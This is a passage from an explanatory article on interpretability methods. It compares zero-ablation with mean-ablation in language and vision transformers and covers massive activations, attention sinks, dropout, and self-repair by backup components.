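The first term is the old difference, which the stream carries forward, and the rest is the change it causes in the layer's output. If each of 12 layers added 10% to the difference, it would roughly triple by the end, while if each cancelled 10%, 28% would remain. Real layers can do either, and they can also change the difference's direction, so the size of the original shift poorly predicts the final effect.

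When a researcher zeroes several components, later layers lose all of those components' average outputs at once. García-Carrasco and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that this matters, from a task in which GPT-2 small predicts the third letter of an acronym. Working back from the last layer, they ablated one component at a time and removed it permanently if the model's predictions changed by less than a chosen threshold. When they replaced activations with zeros, they could remove at most about 20% of the model (not counting the embeddings) before accuracy collapsed. When they used mean activations instead, they produced a model that was 33% smaller and still answered every test question correctly. That model kept all of the MLP blocks but only 2 of the original 144 attention heads.

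The other 142 heads therefore supplied little that this task needed beyond constants. García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the poor results with zeros to a greater chance of pushing components in higher layers off-distribution. But they computed their means on acronym prompts, so the constants could include useful information about the task, such as that the next token should be a capital letter. Part of mean ablation's advantage may come from keeping that information.

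A model can also collapse after many ablations for reasons other than missing averages. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on the indirect object task when they knocked out any single MLP block except the first, but could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first. Their standard knockout method was mean ablation, which leaves the averages in place. The model evidently needed information from these blocks, even though it could do without any one of them.

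When only a few components are ablated, replacing their activations with averages instead of zeros sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with means, and the gap was smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. Most of the damage from zeroing these heads must therefore come from something other than losing their averages.

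### Which ablations are likely to be most disruptive?

The same four effects follow from zeroing a component's output, a stream position or a single coordinate, but in very different amounts.

| What becomes zero | What later layers still receive | Likely disruption |
|---|---|---|
| The whole stream at one position | At that position, only what later layers add | Usually the largest |
| One component's output | The embedding and every other component's output | Small to severe, depending on the component |
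| One coordinate of the stream at one position | All the other coordinates | Usually negligible |

Zeroing a whole stream position is likely to be the most disruptive because the next module to write there adds its output to zero, and normalisation then scales that output up to full length. In another invented example, if the stream normally has length 100 and the module adds a vector of length 2, later modules will receive that vector at up to about 50 times its usual strength. Other positions are also affected because the zeroed token still takes a share of their attention.

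The effect on the final score depends on which token's stream is erased. Erasing a comma's stream late in the model may hardly change the score if attention has already copied the useful information to later positions, but erasing the last token's stream removes most of what the model has computed for its next prediction.

Zeroing one component leaves the rest of the stream in place, so at any one position it usually does less damage than zeroing the whole stream. But researchers often zero a component at every position, which shifts the inputs to later layers throughout the text. The damage should be greatest when the component's average is large compared with the rest of the stream and when many later components use it. Early components are more likely to meet both conditions, because the stream's norm is still small and most of the model comes after them. This fits the finding that GPT-2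 small could not function without its first MLP block, nor the Mamba model without its first layer. This explanation doesn't account for why the Mamba model also needed layer 39.

Zeroing a single coordinate normally matters little because it is such a small part of the stream. If a stream has 4,096 coordinates of equal size, zeroing one makes the others about 0.01% larger after normalisation. Sun and colleagues set a few coordinates of typical size to zero in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and saw no drop in performance. But when they zeroed the same number of massive activations, which are coordinates thousands of times larger than the typical one, performance collapsed in both models.

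## How can zeroing a few values destroy a model's general ability?

Sun and colleagues zeroed very few values, which they call massive activations. They count a number in the residual stream as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a middle layer's residual stream are massive. The largest is about 2,600, and the median is 0.2.

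All four massive activations lie in the same two coordinates of the residual stream. Two are at the first token of the text, and two are at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B has only two massive activations, both at the first token.

### The test on LLaMA2

Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations once per run, in the layer where they first appear, and made no other changes. They then measured perplexity on ordinary text, including Wikipedia articles from the WikiText collection, and average accuracy on five sets of questions about reading, science and common sense.

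| Model | Massive activations | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their means | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The questions in three of the sets have two possible answers and those in the other two have four, so guessing would score about 40% on average. After zeroing, neither model did better than guessing.

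The means came from 100 other texts, so they carry no information about the current input. Replacing the massive activations with their means did no harm, so the model doesn't depend on how their values vary with the text. But it fails when their constant part is removed. The massive activations therefore act as biases, since they are practically the same on every input and later computation depends on them.

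In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation varies little, with a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. If later computation were linear, removing the mean would account for 99.7% of the squared error from zeroing.

The values of the massive activations are constant, but their positions can vary with the input. In LLaMA2-7B, the position of two of them depends on where the first full stop or line break falls, and replacing their values with the mean preserved that information.

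### Why the model needs this constant

The two massive activations at the first token account for almost all of the length of that token's residual stream vector. If each of the other 4,094 coordinates had a size of 0.2, their combined length would be about 13, compared with almost 3,000 for the massive pair. Setting the pair to zero would then make the other coordinates about 230 times larger after normalisation.

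In the intact model, the normalised copy of such a token is close to zero everywhere except in the two massive coordinates, so its key and value are nearly the same in every text. These tokens are the attention sinks, which receive most of the attention in later layers. Sun and colleagues found that what the heads receive from them is also nearly identical across positions and texts, so it acts as a constant added to the head's result. Without the massive activations, the token's key would no longer stand out. Attention should then shift to ordinary tokens, and heads would pass on information they normally leave out.

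*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that attention matters here. In Alibaba's more recent Qwen3-4B, massive activations appear at the first token in layer 7. From there through the middle layers, that token's vector points in almost the same direction whatever the text. When the researchers zeroed this vector in the input to later layers' attention modules, average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 64.4% to 37.9%, and accuracy on four of them was close to chance.

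A copy of the model fine-tuned with the zeros already in place averaged 62.2%, so the model can adapt to losing the first token's vector with little loss in performance. Most of the original drop probably came from removing something the trained weights relied on. But fine-tuning may also have taught the model other ways to obtain the lost information, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect. Adaptation was less successful in a separate experiment on GSM8K, where accuracy was 14.6% instead of 20.3%.

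The choice of coordinates can matter more than their number. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the intact Qwen3-4B scored 86.7%. Shi and colleagues zeroed 10% of the first token's coordinates in three different ways:

- the coordinates with the largest normalisation weights: 87.5%
- random coordinates: 57.5%
- the coordinates with the largest activations: 29.1%

If massive activations exist to provide a constant, a model that already has one shouldn't need them. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a small GPT-2 in which every head had an extra learned key and value, the same for every text. This model predicted text as well as a standard GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. When they fixed the extra key and value at zero, which gives Miller's modified softmax, massive activations still developed, so a zero in the softmax was evidently not a sufficient substitute.

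### Five neurons in a model of 405 billion parameters

*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) traced the massive activations in Llama 3 models to a few neurons in one early MLP block. Each MLP neuron's value in these models is the product of two numbers, each computed with a different weight matrix, so zeroing the neuron's weights in both matrices sets its value to zero on every input.

The researchers zeroed the five neurons with the largest activations. In Llama-3-8B, the weights involved make up about 0.0005% of the model. For comparison, they kept those five and zeroed all the other neurons in the same block, thousands of times as many. The table gives average perplexity on three text collections, then average accuracy on the five question sets that Sun and colleagues used.

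| Model | Intact | Five neurons zeroed | All other neurons in the block zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.2; 73.0% | 122.7; 39.4% | 21.0; 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4; 80.1% | 7,707; 38.9% | 6.9; 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.6; 81.3% | 1,135; 38.1% | 5.8; 76.4% |

Zeroing the five neurons reduced accuracy to the level of guessing in all three models, regardless of size. A researcher who tested only arithmetic could mistake this general failure for a specific loss of arithmetic ability.

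### Some models hardly notice

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 18 models, 17 of which had massive activations. The figures below come from runs that included the special marker developers usually put at the start of each text when training language models.

| Model | WikiText perplexity, intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their means |
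|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Zeroing raised perplexity into the thousands or higher in six of the 17 models, and by a factor of roughly 10 to 25 in three. In the other eight, it changed perplexity by 11% or less. Replacing the values with their means was almost always harmless. In Gemma-3-4B without the start marker, this caused one of its larger changes, raising perplexity from 8.47 to 9.00, while zeroing raised it to 267.

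Lost information alone can't explain the highest perplexities. Mistral-7B chooses among about 33,000 tokens, so a version that had lost all information about the text could still get a perplexity of about 33,000 by spreading its probability evenly over them. The zeroed model's perplexity was 26 million, which means it was confidently predicting wrong tokens. In Li and Janson's terms, most of this damage has to be spoofing.

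Owen and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2-7B without the start marker, as Sun and colleagues had, and got a finite perplexity of 8,115. The infinite value in the earlier test may therefore be a numerical overflow, and it doesn't show that zeroing damages LLaMA-2-7B more than every other model.

Neither size nor family predicts which models collapse. Perplexity rose from 6.88 to 172 in Gemma-3-4B, but only from 9.79 to 10.21 in the 1B version and from 5.49 to 5.52 in the 12B version. Owen and colleagues found a weak tendency for performance to drop more in models whose massive activations appear abruptly in the first few layers, stay constant through the middle and disappear abruptly at the end, though Gemma-7B is an exception.

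The pattern may arise because the researchers zeroed the massive activations only in the layer where they first appear. In Falcon-2-11B, where perplexity rose only from 4.91 to 5.28, massive activations grow in several steps over many layers, so later layers might rebuild most of what the intervention removed. In a model that creates the whole value in one layer, nothing would replace it. Zeroing the massive activations again in every later layer would test this explanation.

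#### Massive activations and attention sinks can come apart

Training experiments by Owen and colleagues complicate Sun and colleagues' account. In a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters, giving each head an additional learned key and value did not remove massive activations. The largest was 1,512, compared with 1,416 in the standard version. Another version replaced the normalisation layers with a different function, and its largest activation was only 47. Its attention was still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. So massive activations are apparently not the only way for a model to create attention sinks.

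Without the start marker, Gemma-7B had no massive activations, and its perplexity on WikiText was 311 million even though nobody had changed anything inside the model. The missing massive activations may not have caused the failure, because leaving out the marker also gives the model a kind of input that it rarely or never saw in training. But an ablation study on Gemma-7B that left out the marker would have no working baseline to compare against.

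### Register tokens in vision models

The same contrast between zero and the mean occurs with whole tokens. A vision transformer divides an image into small square patches and gives each patch its own token. Some vision transformers also have register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image. Researchers introduced registers because models without them tended to store information about the whole image in some patch tokens, which made those patches less useful for locating objects.

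Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, studied the registers of DINOv2 and DINOv3, two families of vision models from Meta. They replaced all four registers after every layer, so the registers could not collect any information about the image along the way. They tried four replacements:

- zero
- the average register vector for that layer, computed over 5,000 images
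- random noise with the same mean and variance as the real registers
- the registers from another image

The researchers then used the model's final vectors for three tasks: naming the object in an image, finding matching points in two images, and labelling the regions of an image. These are the results for the small version of DINOv3.

| Registers | Classification | Matching points | Labelling regions |
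|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.0% | 78.9% | 78.5% |
| Zero | 25.4% | 57.8% | 47.6% |
| Average | 62.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Noise | 62.0% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| From another image | 62.0% | 78.6% | 78.6% |

The replacements other than zeroing show that the registers could hold the information for a completely different image with no loss in accuracy. The model needs something that resembles a register, but not the information from that particular image. A researcher who saw only the second row would wrongly conclude that classification depends on that information, since zeroing the registers lowers accuracy by 36.6 percentage points. The pattern was the same in a larger version of DINOv3, where zeroing reduced accuracy from 73.3% to 36.8% and each of the other replacements gave 73.4%.

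As a control, Parodi and colleagues zeroed four randomly chosen patch tokens instead of the four registers. Classification scores fell by about one point or less in the small models and by at most 2.3 points in the larger ones. So the damage from zeroing the registers doesn't come simply from having four zero vectors among the tokens.

In DINOv3, the alternative replacements left the patch vectors almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 or 0.999 to the originals (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.58 after zeroing. The replacements may have been harmless only because they were too weak, but this is also what we'd expect if the patches make little use of the image-specific part of the registers. In DINOv2, the replacements had a larger effect, with similarities of about 0.95 to 0.96, and performance still stayed within about one point.

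Zeroing the registers also changed the model's attention patterns, and the change grew from layer to layer. By the last layer of DINOv3, it was 177 times as large as when the registers were replaced with their averages, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

Sun and colleagues had already found that registers work like constants. When they fixed the registers of four DINOv2 models at their averages in every layer, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. In the largest of the four, the massive activations were all in one register. Parodi and colleagues add a direct comparison with zeroing, which shows how misleading the zero result is.

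Parodi and colleagues also found that individual registers contain information about the object in the image, and that zeroing different registers disrupts attention by different amounts. But the model performs just as well on the three tasks with registers from another image, so it doesn't need this information for them. The findings therefore don't show that each register has a specialised role in recognising objects. Parodi and colleagues limit their conclusion to uses of the model that leave its weights unchanged. Registers could matter more if somebody fine-tuned the model for a new task.

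### What a loss of coherence looks like

Text is coherent if its sentences make sense, follow from one another and stay on the subject. Perplexity on human writing is related to coherence, but it doesn't measure how coherent the model's text is when it continues from its own output. A model that writes "the the the" could also get a low perplexity on its own output, because a repeated word is easy to predict.

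Accuracy on a broad set of questions also measures general ability, but it can disagree with perplexity, so either score alone can mislead. When Oh and colleagues zeroed all but five neurons in one block of Llama-3-8B, average perplexity more than doubled but accuracy fell by only 2 points. The same kind of ablation in Llama-3-70B raised perplexity only from 5.4 to 6.9 but reduced accuracy by about 21 points.

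We also need to look at generated text to find a loss of coherence. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) did this in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* for five models with about a billion parameters each. They zeroed weights rather than activations, between 25% and 100% of one weight matrix in one layer at a time. The damaged models then answered 20 prompts, such as a request to describe a scene in which a boy is pushing a girl.

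Some of these interventions are equivalent to zeroing activations. An MLP block in these models has three matrices, called gate, up and down, and zeroing any one of them entirely makes the block's output zero. Zeroing the whole key matrix instead makes every attention score zero, so each head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see.

The intact Gemma-3-1B described the boy and the girl in ordinary sentences. The damaged versions failed in different ways:

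- With the gate matrix in layer 0 at zero, the model wrote only "the. the. the."
- With the up matrix in layer 8 at zero, it wrote vague sentences such as "The girl is the girl. She has a thing."
- With the key matrix in layer 12 at zero, it repeated the sentence from the prompt with almost no variation.

The first two examples are both zero-ablations of an MLP block. One left nothing that resembles a sentence, while the other left grammatical sentences with hardly any content. An accuracy score might be equally low for both. When Oh and colleagues zeroed the five neurons in a chat version of Llama-3-8B, the model repeated the user's prompt, a failure like the third example.

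Roll and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms from a test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The most common symptoms were repetition loops, in 43% of outputs, and off-topic answers, in 39%. The meaning was unclear in 14%.

These rates overstate the damage from zeroing, because intact models can also repeat themselves or wander off the subject. The researchers usually had the models choose the most likely token at every step, which encourages loops. In a test of Gemma-3-1B with gate lesions, adding some randomness and a repetition penalty eliminated the loops, although the weights were just as damaged. The intact model should therefore answer the same prompts under the same settings, and repetition shouldn't be the only measure.

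Simple counts can supplement another model's evaluation of the answers. Roll and colleagues measured answer length and word variety. Lesions in the first half of Gemma-3-1B reduced both, but zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights did not cause the same reduction.

Damaging a single layer can also cause no visible symptoms. Roll and colleagues found none when they damaged one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. But when they zeroed 25% of the gate matrix in several layers at once, 41% of the outputs contained loops. Doing the same to the key matrix produced loops in about 2% of outputs.

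### When the mean does no better than zero

Zero-ablation and mean-ablation differ most when a component's average activation is large and later layers rely on it. Owen and colleagues replaced massive activations in OPT-6.7B with zero and with their mean, and neither replacement harmed the model, apparently because later layers don't rely on those values.

If later computation relies on the part of an activation that varies with the input, replacing the activation with either zero or its average fails. The DINO models have a [CLS] token that collects information about the whole image. When Parodi and colleagues replaced it with zero throughout the network, classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 kinds of object. Replacing it with the average [CLS] vector gave the same accuracy.

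This result was almost inevitable, because the classifier reads the final [CLS] vector and gives every image the same answer if that vector is always the same. [CLS] is still a useful contrast with the registers. It shows that replacing activations with their averages is not always harmless, so the harmless result for registers reflects something specific to them.

Replacing values with zero or with their average also has similar effects when the average is close to zero, which limits one of the controls that Roll and colleagues used. To check whether their results depended on using zero, they replaced the damaged weights in Gemma-3-1B with the average weight of the matrix. The two versions moved the model's next-token predictions almost equally far from those of the intact model, with a median difference of about 2%. Roll and colleagues conclude that the choice of zero is not critical to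 their design.

But the positive and negative weights in a matrix nearly cancel, so their average is close to zero. Together, the replacement values were only 0.2% of the size of the weights they replaced. An MLP block whose gate matrix consists of such values still outputs almost nothing, so later layers lose the block's average output, which can be large even when the average weight is small. To find out how much of the incoherence comes from losing that average output, a researcher would have to leave the weights alone and replace the block's output with its average over many texts.

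## Does training with dropout make zero a safe value?

Dropout is a training method that sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero. The later components of a model trained this way have received many zeros, but whether zero-ablation gives them familiar inputs depends on which values dropout set to zero and how many at once.

With a dropout rate of p, the training program sets each value to zero with probability p and divides every surviving value by 1 − p. At a rate of 0.1, a value of 9 becomes 0 in a tenth of training passes and 10 in the rest, which keeps its average at 9:

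0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Dropout sets a new random selection of values to zero on each training pass. Because any value may be missing, the network can't rely on one exact combination of values, which makes it less likely to memorise its training data. Developers switch dropout off after training.

### Dropout rarely removes a whole component

Dropout usually acts on single numbers rather than on the whole vectors that zero-ablation usually removes. A head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers at each position. If dropout acted on each of them independently at a rate of 0.1, the probability of all 64 being zero together would be 10⁻⁶⁴, so it would never happen in practice. A typical pass would set about six of them to zero, and later components could often make up for the loss using the other 58.

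Dropout on attention weights works differently, because a single weight controls everything a head takes from one token. If a head gives all its attention to one token, dropout removes that weight in 10% of passes, and the head's output at that position is then exactly zero. If the head instead spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens, the probability of losing all 20 weights at once is only 10⁻²⁰. Usually about 18 survive, and after rescaling, the total attention typically differs from its normal value by about 7%.

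Attention sinks bring many heads closer to the one-token case. If a head gives 60% of its attention to a name and 40% to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, the head's output is also close to zero in the 10% of passes where dropout removes the weight on the name.

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) gives GPT-2's dropout rate as 0.1. Standard implementations of GPT-2 apply dropout to the embeddings, the attention weights, and the output of each attention module and MLP block before it is added to the residual stream. The table shows how often dropout at this rate would produce some common zero-ablations at one position in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 coordinates.

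| What becomes zero | What dropout has to remove | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate of an MLP block's output | That coordinate | 10% |
| A head that attends to one token | One attention weight | 10% |
| A head that attends equally to 20 tokens | 20 attention weights | 10⁻²⁰ |
| An MLP block's whole output | 768 coordinates | 10⁻⁷⁶⁸ |

Researchers also tend to zero a component at every position in a text. Even if a head attended to only one token from each position, dropout at a rate of 0.1 would zero its output throughout a 100-token text with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

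Later components can process a zero incorrectly even if they often received zeros during training. When the component from earlier outputs 9 or 11, dropout means that later components receive 0, 10 or 12.2 during training, so a nonlinear component could learn that 0 marks a missing value. But if the normal outputs are −1, 0 and 1, a component that receives only that value can't distinguish a missing value from an ordinary 0.

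Dropout seems to have given GPT-2 small only limited protection against zeroing. Zeroing did much more damage than mean ablation in García-Carrasco and colleagues' experiment, and much more than substituting the best constant in Li and Janson's. But neither experiment included a copy of GPT-2 trained without dropout, which zeroing might have damaged even more.

### Most recent language models don't use it

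Dropout has become rare in large language models. According to Liu and colleagues, BERT, GPT-2 and Google's T5 used a rate of 0.1, while LLaMA's developers report no dropout. Machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka writes that most models after GPT-2 no longer use dropout (quoted in Thomas 2026, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c*).

This is because these models usually see each piece of training text only once, so there is little risk of memorising it and dropout mainly makes learning harder. Liu and colleagues trained versions of BERT and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) at different dropout rates. The versions without dropout predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Thomas trained a model the size of GPT-2 small once with dropout and once without. Its loss on unseen text was 3.692 with dropout and 3.641 without,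 or perplexities of about 40 and 38.

So dropout can't justify zero-ablation for most current models. It also doesn't neatly explain which models tolerate zeros. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing GPT-2's massive activations barely harmed the model, and dropout may be the reason. But the 1B and 12B versions of Gemma-3 also tolerated such zeroing, while the 4B version did not, and there is no sign that Google trained only the 4B version without dropout.

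#### Dropping whole heads and layers

Some training methods do remove whole components. *UniDrop* (2021) describes DropHead and HeadMask, which drop entire attention heads, and LayerDrop, which drops layers. DropHead and HeadMask were designed to prevent a few heads from dominating, a pattern that Michel and colleagues had found with zero-ablation.

These methods provide a much better argument for zero. Zeroing both outputs of a layer skips the layer, as LayerDrop does during training. A researcher who zeroes one layer of a model trained with LayerDrop therefore recreates a condition that occurred in training. The argument doesn't extend to ablating heads, because the same model may never have run without one particular head.

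Dropping whole attention heads during training can also improve a model. In *Scheduled DropHead* (2020), it raised an English-to-German translation model's score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, from 28.7 to 29.4. Ordinary dropout on the attention modules left the score at 28.7.

But large language models have little reason to use these methods either. *No Train No Gain* (2023) finds that dropping layers prevents overfitting when a model goes through its training data many times. It points out that one study of layer dropping went through the data 186 times, compared with 40 for the original BERT. The largest language models, it adds, typically don't finish a single pass.

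### A backup can make an important module look irrelevant

When dropout does prepare a model for missing components, the model may learn to replace a missing component with another one. Zero-ablation would then understate how much the intact model uses the original component.

An appendix to Redwood Research's *Causal scrubbing* (2022) gives an example with three modules, M1, M2 and M3. The model normally relies on M1 and M2. During training, dropout sometimes removed M2, so the model learned to use M3 in those cases and can do almost as well with it. If M2's average output is zero, zero-ablation and mean ablation are the same intervention, and both make M2 look irrelevant. But resample ablation of M2 makes the model perform much worse.

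The mechanism is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose there are two equally common answers, and M2 and M3 both output +1 for one and −1 for the other. A later layer follows M2 unless M2's output is 0, in which case it follows M3. With M1 intact throughout, accuracy would be:

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Zero M2 | 100% |
| Replace M2's output with its output on a random input | 50% |
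| Zero M3 | 100% |
| Zero both M2 and M3 | 50% |

Zero is a special value for this model because the later layer uses the backup when M2 outputs zero. After resampling, M2 still outputs +1 or −1, so the later layer uses M2's output even when it is wrong. The resampling result shows that the intact model's answers depend on M2.

The zero result is also correct. It shows that M2 isn't necessary, because the model can answer just as well without it. But it is a mistake to conclude from this that the intact model doesn't use M2.

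Redwood's researchers call their example "somewhat unrealistic". They think dropout makes zero-ablation only slightly more reasonable, because we rarely know how a model handles dropout internally. Their other objections to zero and mean ablation don't depend on dropout.

### Self-repair also occurs without dropout

Real models also contain backups. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found three "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the output in the indirect object task, and eight backup heads that contribute more when the name movers are missing. The backup heads partly offset the ablation, which makes them another source of self-repair besides the rescaling described earlier.

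Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the backups compensate for ablated name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the correct name's logit is 2.57 higher than the competing name's, which gives odds of about 13 to 1. With all three name movers ablated, the gap is still 2.29, or about 10 to 1. The backups' direct contribution to the gap roughly triples, from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that the backups were responsible, they ablated the name movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run, and the gap shrank by a further 0.57.

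Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backups, because GPT-2 was trained with it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without any form of dropout, including layer dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's top answer.

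The model still compensated for ablations. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP blocks normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, but they lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

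McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair can arise without it. They write that this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2, since we can't determine how much dropout contributes in one model from another trained without it.

Liu and colleagues give some reason to think that dropout adds redundancy. They tried to change individual facts in their BERT models with two editing methods. MEND worked better on models trained without dropout, while ReFT worked equally well on both. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit may miss some of them. If they are right, zeroing a component that holds one copy would also have little effect. They didn't test this, but they released their models, so someone could measure self-repair in versions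 of the same model trained with and without dropout.

Self-repair in models trained without dropout is puzzling, because a model never loses an attention layer in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks a component by accident, which would favor models that still work without it. They call this "natural dropout" but have no direct evidence for it. Self-repair could instead be a side effect of how models normally work.

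### Where the repair comes from

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text rather than a narrow task, and ablated single heads rather than whole layers. They started with a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the correct token's logit if nothing later responds to it. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

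Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit. Ablating the head removes that contribution, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair appeared in many later heads of several models, but it was incomplete and very uneven. The same head's effect could be almost fully restored on one token and hardly at all on another. Sometimes the repair was larger than the original effect, so the prediction improved after the ablation.

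Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which scales up the rest of the residual stream when an ablation shortens it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this figure rough because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme cases from dominating. The rescaling is automatic and doesn't involve another component taking over the head's function.

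Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Zeroing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP block made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt.

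Attention heads can also compensate for an ablation. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of a name the model is already predicting. When the three name movers are ablated, these two heads have less of a prediction to suppress, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) finds that they explain 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads instead copy the name themselves, and attend to it more when the name movers are ablated.

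Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, with the earliest one normally doing it and signalling to the others that it is done. If a researcher ablates the first head, the signal never arrives and a later head does the job. In support, they found that the backup heads start copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. But induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way, so the explanation can't cover every head.

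### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like a response to damage was already happening in the intact model. In four models, they found one or two neurons that account for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer when judging whether a statement is true. They call these neurons the core, and they changed the core's activation in steps in the experiment described earlier.

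On their dose scale, λ runs from +1 (the original activation) through 0 (the midpoint) to −1 (the activation on the partner statement). Within that range, the contribution E of a later unit, usually a single neuron, to the right answer roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core's signal, and γ is the slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it works against the signal.

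One counterweight neuron in Mistral-7B has own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. It lowers the margin for the right answer by 0.79 in the intact model (λ = 1), but by only 0.39 when the core's signal is removed (λ = 0). Its contribution rises by 0.40 because it is opposing a weaker signal with the same slope, though a researcher might conclude that it had started compensating for the removal.

The same equation can describe a unit that looks inactive until an ablation. If own = 1 and γ = −1, the contribution is 0 in the intact model and 1 at the midpoint. A researcher who compared only these two points would think a dormant backup had switched on, but the contribution is already 0.5 at λ = 0.5.

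Of the 81 units that could receive the core's signal, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, but the researchers had selected units connected to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The straight line is an approximation. It explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at two doses left out of the fit, and slightly curved lines fitted those doses better.

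Ahmad and colleagues tested ten later heads on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. By far the strongest was one of the two heads from *Copy Suppression*, with a slope of −0.89. Five heads known as backups had much weaker negative slopes, between −0.02 and −0.13. For two other backups, the slope was too close to zero to measure. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components may respond only after an ablation, which their experiments do not rule out.

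Ahmad and colleagues also found that the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in three example neurons. Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30% comes from a different intervention, removing a head's output, which usually shortens the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues instead moved the core towards its value on another statement, which need not shorten the stream. They say their limit doesn't apply to ablations that delete a component's output.

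#### The dose that zero delivers

A researcher who sets an activation to zero doesn't choose the dose. It depends on the activation's values on the two statements. Suppose a neuron reads 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint m is 4. Zero has a dose of 2m/Δ, where Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one:

- on the true statement, Δ = 2 − 6 = −4, so λ = 8/(−4) = −2
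- on the false statement, Δ = 6 − 2 = 4, so λ = 8/4 = +2

On the true statement, zeroing the neuron more than reverses its signal, because zero is even lower than the 2 that normally indicates a false statement. Later components therefore receive an exaggerated signal for "false". They receive the same signal on the false statement, where it is correct but stronger than normal. Zeroing this neuron could therefore make the model worse at recognising true statements and better at recognising false ones. Testing only one kind of statement would give a misleading result, and averaging over both could hide the two effects.

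Doses of −2 and +2 lie outside the range where the linear fit holds. The formula still gives the direction of zero's effect on the later components, but multiplying γ by 2 would probably overestimate their response, which levels off past −1.

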